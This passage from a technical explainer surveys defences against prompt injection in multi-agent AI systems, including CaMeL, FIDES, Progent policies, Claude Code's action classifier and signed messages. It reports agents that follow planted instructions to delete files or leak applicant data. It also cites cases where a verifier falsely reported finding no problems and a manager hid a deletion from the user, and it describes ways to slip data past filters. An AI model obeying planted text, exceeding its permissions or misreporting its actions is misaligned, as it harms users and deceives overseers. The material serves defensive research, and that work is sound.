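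Garby and colleagues also found errors in how CaMeL tracks data. When a condition depends on a secret, CaMeL tags any variable that the program changes as a result. If the condition is false, the program skips the change and the variable gets no tag, even though its unchanged value also reveals something about the secret. By combining two such conditions, a program can copy a secret into a variable that CaMeL treats as public.

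Multi-CaMeL uses an extended version of the same interpreter, so Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that it may sometimes fail to enforce its first rule. An attacker can't write the manager's program, so an exploit would probably require the planning model to produce a suitable pattern by accident. CaMeL also reruns programs that fail, and each failure can reveal one bit of a secret. Multi-CaMeL doesn't have this second leak because it doesn't retry.

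Garby and colleagues propose an alternative, LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label and every operation passes labels on. They used the proof checker Lean to verify that changing the untrusted inputs can't alter the probabilities of trusted outcomes unless the program explicitly reclassifies data. The one exception is that untrusted inputs can still alter those probabilities by affecting whether the program finishes. This guarantee is stronger than control-flow integrity because it also rules out branch steering. An agent written in LLMbda resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on the banking tasks and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without its policies.

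The guarantee for multi-CaMeL also covers only trees in which each worker has one manager and keeps no memory of earlier calls. If the email worker remembered earlier calls, its context window could contain text derived from an applicant's record when the next instruction arrived. Agents that share memory or talk to one another as equals would need further rules. For such systems, Peters-Gill and colleagues suggest as a general principle that text should never become more trusted just because it has moved to another agent.

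### Tracking labels in other systems

FIDES, the design from Costa and colleagues, is less rigid than CaMeL because its planning model may read untrusted data. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that, in exchange, the model's context window counts as untrusted once it has read such data, and policies restrict what the model can do next. FIDES therefore depends on policies more than multi-CaMeL does. It stopped every attack on AgentDojo when it had suitable policies, but was still open to practical attacks without them.

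FIDES uses two kinds of label, one for whether data is trustworthy and one for who may read it. When an agent combines data from several sources, the result counts as untrusted if any source is. Only people allowed to read every source may read the result. If the recruiter and Julie may read the applicants' records, and Julie and Dana may read the salary table, only Julie may read a report based on both.

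Microsoft has added FIDES to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature, announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). FIDES treats an unlabeled tool as trusted and public, so a developer who connects a worker as a tool without labeling its output could recreate boundary laundering. The quarantined model in this release answers only one prompt and can't use tools, so it can't replace a worker that needs several steps. Microsoft considers quarantined workers of that kind feasible but hasn't included them.

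Labels are also only as reliable as the software that carries them. *Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who has taken over an agent that relays data and can make it remove a label or attach a valid one from an unrelated, trusted value. In the paper's design, the software that runs the tools signs each label and keeps its own record of what has entered each agent's context, so it doesn't have to rely on what an agent reports. This design blocked all of the paper's test attacks. A simpler tracker worked equally well within one trusted program but failed once a label had passed through a compromised agent.

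However, signatures can't prove that a statement is true. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) finds that such checks reject invalid messages but still accept false claims from a compromised agent that is allowed to sign them.

A model's own output is harder to label. If the quarantined model reads 50 records and writes one sentence, no current method can reliably determine which records affected the sentence. *Kairos* (2026) describes this as an open problem and, as a precaution, gives anything an agent writes to storage the labels of everything the agent has read so far. This prevents untrusted text from losing its label when it passes through a file or a saved preference, but it also places unnecessary restrictions on a lot of harmless output.

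In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai and Wen (2026) instead look for these influences after the run has finished. Their tool, NeuroTaint, traces how untrusted text affected later actions, including when an agent reworded it, based a decision on it or stored it in memory. In 400 scenarios from 20 agent frameworks, it found far more of these influences than a tracker based on FIDES. It could help the recruiter's company work out how an applicant's text had led to an email, but it could not stop the email from being sent.

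## Checking each action before it runs

NeuroTaint can trace how an applicant's text led to an email, but only after the email has gone out. With a per-action check, software tests each proposed tool call before it runs. In the running example, the check would examine the email worker's call to send_email and allow it, block it or ask a person to decide.

### Where to put the check

Suppose again that an applicant's record contains a notice telling the company to send the full list of applicants to an outside address. The company could look for the attack at three points.

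| Position | What the check examines |
|---|---|
| Before the manager reads the database worker's report | The report, including the applicant's notice |
| Between the manager and the email worker | An instruction such as "Send the full list of applicants to the records office" |
| At the tool call | send_email, with the recipient's address and the text of the message |

Only the check at the tool call examines the action itself. A filter at the first point, such as Bedrock's guardrail, can use only the wording of the notice to predict what it might lead the manager to do. At the second point, the email worker hasn't yet turned the task into a tool call. The instruction in the table contains no address, and the worker may take one from text further down in the same message.

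*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for checking tool calls and gives two reasons for checking at that point. Everything an agent does to the outside world goes through a tool call. A call also has a fixed structure, with a tool name and typed values, so ordinary code can test it without interpreting free text. This check can't catch a false final answer from the manager to the recruiter, because that answer is not a tool call.

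A tool call also leaves out the reason for the action. An email to a recruitment agency may be what the recruiter asked for or the result of planted text, and the call looks the same either way. To tell the difference, the checker needs the recruiter's original request as well as the call.

The checker can be code, a model or a person.

| Checker | How it decides | Common failure |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Compares the call's values with written rules | Allows harm that no rule describes |
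| Model | Reads the user's request and the call | Accepts a harmful call that seems authorized |
| Person | Reads a prompt describing the call | Approves without reading |

A check written in code gives the same answer every time, however persuasive the planted text is. Checks by a model or a person can handle cases that no rule covers, but their results vary.

### One rule for the email worker

Ordinary code could apply this rule to every email the worker tries to send:

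```
allow send_email when
    every recipient's address ends in "@company.example"
    and no value from the private table appears
        in the subject, body or attachments
otherwise block the call
```

The first condition has to test the end of the address, because an attacker can register a longer address that contains the company's name. For the second condition, the code needs its own access to the private table, and the developer has to choose which columns to check. Checking employees' names would block any email that mentions a colleague, so the rule works best for values that rarely appear by chance, such as Social Security numbers.

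| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| An applicant's notice gets the list of applicants sent to an outside address | blocked by the first condition |
| OMNI-LEAK's planted text gets Social Security numbers sent to an outside address | blocked by both conditions |
| An employee uses the same attack to get the numbers sent to a company address | blocked by the second condition |
| The same employee gets the worker to write the numbers out in words | missed |
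| Planted text gets the list of applicants sent to an employee who shouldn't have it | missed |
| Planted text makes the worker send Julie twenty copies of the summary | missed |
| An applicant gets a false or glowing summary sent to Julie | missed |
| Planted text gets the numbers copied into the public table | missed |

The code could remove spaces and dashes before comparing numbers, but an attacker can disguise a number in more ways than the developer can list. The data labels in CaMeL and FIDES work better because they stay with a value when its form changes. The last attack, which worked on Claude Sonnet 4 in some OMNI-LEAK runs, doesn't involve an email, so stopping it requires a separate rule for the database worker's tool.

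The rule would also block a legitimate email to a recruitment agency. The developer could add the agency's address to the rule, but planted text could then make an agent send the applicant list there.

### Rules that change with the task

Progent uses rules of this kind but adapts them to each request. A policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids a tool when its input values meet certain conditions. The software applies the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. By default, the agent then receives an error message with an instruction to try something else.

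A model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent reads any outside data. As the agent learns more, the model can propose a new policy. If the current policy already allows every call that the new one would allow, the software adopts the new one automatically. Otherwise the change needs approval, even if it only swaps one permission for another. An SMT solver, a program that works out whether logical conditions can all be true at once, compares the two policies, so planted text can't influence the comparison.

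In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice:

1. The first policy allows the agent only to search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack. The model proposes adding the tools for reading mail and posting to Slack, and this change needs approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The model proposes limiting posts to that name, and the software adopts the limit automatically.
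4. One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The policy doesn't allow the agent to send email, so the software blocks the call.

Unlike a fixed plan, Progent can handle this request, but it relies on someone to approve the right changes. If an attacker had written the email that lists the tasks, the permissions needed for them would look as legitimate as Alice's.

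With GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on ASB, another benchmark for agents, without reducing the number of tasks completed. The first policy alone cut the AgentDojo rate to 2.5 percent. In these tests, the software approved every proposed expansion to simulate a careless user. The results therefore measure how well the model wrote and updated the rules, and a careful approver might have stopped more attacks. Only 6 percent of the updates on AgentDojo needed approval.

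*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and that Progent's updates depend on a model to filter out malicious instructions. The solver resolves the second problem only if someone reviews the expansions it flags. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't stop attacks that use only the permissions a task needs, such as tricking an agent into preferring the attacker's product.

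In a manager-led system, the model should write the policy from the recruiter's request, not the manager's instructions, for the same reason as with token scopes.

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* describes two systems from 2026. SEAgent enforces access rules based on attributes, which can include an agent's role. VIGIL verifies an action before committing to it. It reduced attack success by more than 22 percent compared with other defences that adapt during a task.

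### A model that judges the call

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can delegate work to subagents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which a model, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. Actions that only read files, and edits to files inside the user's project, run without review. Most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and the creation of subagents, go to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow them.

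The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's explanations so they can't influence the classifier's decision. It also removes tool results, which keeps planted text away from the classifier. If a file contains an instruction to post the user's passwords to a website, the classifier doesn't receive that instruction, but it can still block the post because the user didn't ask for it.

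The review works as follows:

1. The classifier gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
2. If it says to block, it considers the same call again and reasons step by step. It works out what the call would really do, then compares it with more than 20 rules against things like sending internal data outside or disabling logs. It also considers a list of exceptions and what the user has authorized. Anything the agent decided to do by itself counts as unauthorized.
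3. If the classifier still objects, the software blocks the call and tells the agent to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops the agent and turns to the user.

| Error | First step alone | Both steps |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked, out of 10,000 real ones | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed, out of 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data thefts missed, out of 1,000 artificial ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

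An agent's action is overeager if it is meant to help but goes beyond what the user authorized. With only 52 examples, the classifier's true miss rate could be about 8 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

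The limit of three consecutive blocks matters because managers tend to retry failed steps. If each attempt at data theft had an independent 5.7 percent chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 16 percent of the time (1 − 0.943³). The real figure is probably lower, because a classifier that has blocked one version of a request is likely to block the next.

A worker treats the manager's instruction as a message from its user, so a classifier that reviewed only the email worker would find that the worker's "user" had asked it to send out the applicant list. Claude Code therefore also runs the classifier when the main agent delegates a task, so the classifier can compare the task with what the person asked for. The recruiter asked for a summary for Julie, so an instruction to send the full list elsewhere should stand out.

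The classifier runs again when the subagent finishes, this time on everything the subagent did. If it finds a problem, the software adds a warning to the subagent's report but still passes the report to the main agent. The main agent might ignore the warning, and the subagent has already acted by then. A separate filter scans tool results for planted instructions and adds similar warnings.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an outside test in which Trajectory Labs ran 72 indirect-injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09 percent succeeded without the check, so the test is weak evidence of how much the check adds. The effect of a similar feature in OpenAI's Codex was clearer: it cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03 to 5.83 percent. Testers have found ways to evade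 alignment checks, including Anthropic's.

### Asking a person

A person can also approve each call, but people often agree to whatever the agent proposes. In Anthropic's first published count, users approved 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in its August 2026 count they approved 97 percent. These figures alone don't prove carelessness, because most prompts are probably for harmless commands.

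An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a request to run an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it, while the classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

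The testers worked in an artificial environment, so they may have been less careful than with their own files. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its automatic check does better than people. Still, the decline over a session supports South's warning about too many prompts.

People reviewed larger decisions more closely. Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of the plans it presented for approval but only 3 percent of requests to run a single action. A company might therefore get more careful reviews by asking the recruiter once, before any email goes out, to confirm the recipients and the text. The prompt should show the values in the tool call, not the manager's description of the email.

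Nobody could review every action in a very large team. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which one lead agent and 999 helpers wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. If each agent had proposed one action a minute, a person would have had to review about 1.7 million actions.

Anthropic combined several automatic safeguards instead. Each agent ran in a sandbox (an isolated environment) with no internet access. A gateway outside the sandboxes handled the agents' requests to the model, the shared code and a shared database. A classifier checked every shell command and file edit before it ran, which is stricter than auto mode, which lets edits inside a project through. Another monitor reviewed all the agents' actions offline. Zhang and colleagues write that no single layer of defence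 is enough to contain a team of agents.

The sandbox reduced the harm a classifier mistake could do, because an agent without internet access can't send data to a stranger. The email worker can't have that protection, since its job is to send messages. The experiment also kept the agents away from web pages and other outside text, so it is better evidence that a large team can work under these safeguards than that the safeguards would stop a planted instruction.

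### A second worker as the checker

A manager can ask a second worker to verify what the first one did, instead of adding a separate check. This may catch ordinary mistakes, but planted text can mislead both workers.

In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested how managers decide which workers to trust. They built 1,890 tasks, each with a manager and four workers. In each task, one worker had private instructions to pursue a risky goal, while the other three had goals aligned with the user's.

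In one run, the user asked for Python best practices from a local web page that contained a planted instruction to delete a file. The first worker fetched the page, deleted the file and returned the advice. The manager then sent a second worker to verify the result. The second worker also fetched the page, confirmed that the title, headings and all nine requested topics matched, and carried out the same deletion.

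The manager accepted both reports and gave the user a confident summary that didn't mention the deletion. No one restored the file. Only one of the four workers had a risky goal, so at least one of these two followed the page's instructions without being privately told to.

In another run, the verifier caused the harm. The user wanted one file made read-only, and the first worker did this correctly. The verifier then followed an instruction planted in the system's memory, made a configuration file writable by everyone, and reported that its check had found no problems.

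Both verifiers had tools that could change files, and both read planted text. A safer verifier would have read-only access and compare the files with their state before the task. Ordinary code could make this comparison too. In the first run, the comparison would have shown that a file was missing, though the user never asked anyone to delete it.

When the manager changed course also made a large difference. In tasks where all four workers reported and the evidence contradicted a risky recommendation, if the manager changed course before the first action, the risk spread in 13.4 percent of tasks, and if it did so afterwards, the risk spread in 56.5 percent. Once a dangerous action had finished, the harm remained in 96.1 percent of cases.

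Mao and colleagues then required a check before any worker changed files. They used MiniMax-M3 as the manager in three agent frameworks. The table shows their score for harm at the end of a task, from 0 to 100, where higher scores mean more harm.

| Framework | Default | With a required check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 17.3 |
| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 17.7 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 21.6 |

The required check improved six of the researchers' eight measures in OpenCode and Pi, including how often the agents recognized a risk, but it hardly changed the final harm. In OpenCode, it raised the average time per task from 153 to 341 seconds. Only two measures improved in OpenClaw, perhaps because that framework often failed to return safer workers' replies to the manager.

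The manager also relied on the labels attached to its workers. When Mao and colleagues reversed the labels showing which workers belonged to the manager's own model family, the manager obtained the risky worker's response in 74.6 percent of tasks, up from 25.9 percent. Of the three measures they tried, hiding the labels helped most consistently. Proving that the labels were genuine increased the final harm in all three frameworks, though only slightly in OpenClaw. Such proof confirms which model is replying but doesn't establish that the reply is safe.

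### Four defences on one system

A company can combine checks at several points. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy tried 14 attack routes on a system that analyses financial documents. The system has a manager and five workers, which retrieve documents, run code, analyse data, check compliance and write the output. The researchers wrote 50 attacks for each route, ran them on three models from 2024 and reported the highest of the three success rates.

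The system's standing instructions already required agents to reject unauthorized requests, but attackers could still make four of the six agents act outside their role. Planting a document was the most successful method, at 48 percent. Other methods included sending a reply so long that it pushed the manager's instructions out of its context window (28 percent) and adding text that kept the manager from ending a hijacked task (24 percent).

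They then added four defences:

- Each message between agents carries a cryptographic signature and a record of who contributed to it. Agents set aside unsigned messages.
- A filter at every agent checks the format and length of messages and uses a classifier to look for instructions.
- Each agent can use only the tools its role needs, which software outside the model enforces.
- A monitor looks for unusual patterns in the messages, such as an unexpected recipient.

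The table shows the attack success rate for each group of routes. The last column weights each group by its number of routes.

| Defence | User's input (3 routes) | Tool outputs (4) | Messages between agents (4) | Through the manager (3) | All 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% | 31.2% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% | 21.0% |
| Filters at every agent | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% | 18.1% |
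| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% | 26.1% |
| Monitoring of messages | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% | 21.7% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

The paper gives the combined rate as 4.2 percent, but its own figures for the four groups average 3.2 percent. By either figure, the combination did much better than any single defence, because each defence mainly protected against different routes. Together, the four defences added about 225 milliseconds to a task that normally took 4.8 seconds. The filter's classifier wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of harmless messages.

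Limiting tools by role had the smallest effect on the overall rate, but it stopped every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role. Most of the remaining attacks presumably used permitted tools, as an attack on the email worker would.

The result for signed messages is harder to explain. If the database worker includes an applicant's notice in its report, it will still sign the report, and the manager will accept it. Signing should therefore stop forged messages but not boundary laundering, and a company shouldn't count on seeing the drop from 31 to 2.8 percent in its own system. It is also odd that the filters made no difference to attacks between agents, since they examined every message that entered or left an agent.

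A test of one system by two researchers can show that these routes exist and that defences at different points can complement one another, but it can't establish the rates for other systems, especially those with newer models. The researchers also designed the attacks and the defences themselves. They revised failed attacks to get past the standing instructions, but tested the four defences against a fixed set. An attacker who knew about the defences could keep revising. Paul and Nandy cite a review of 78 studies in which such adaptive attacks succeeded more than 85 percent of the time against leading defences.
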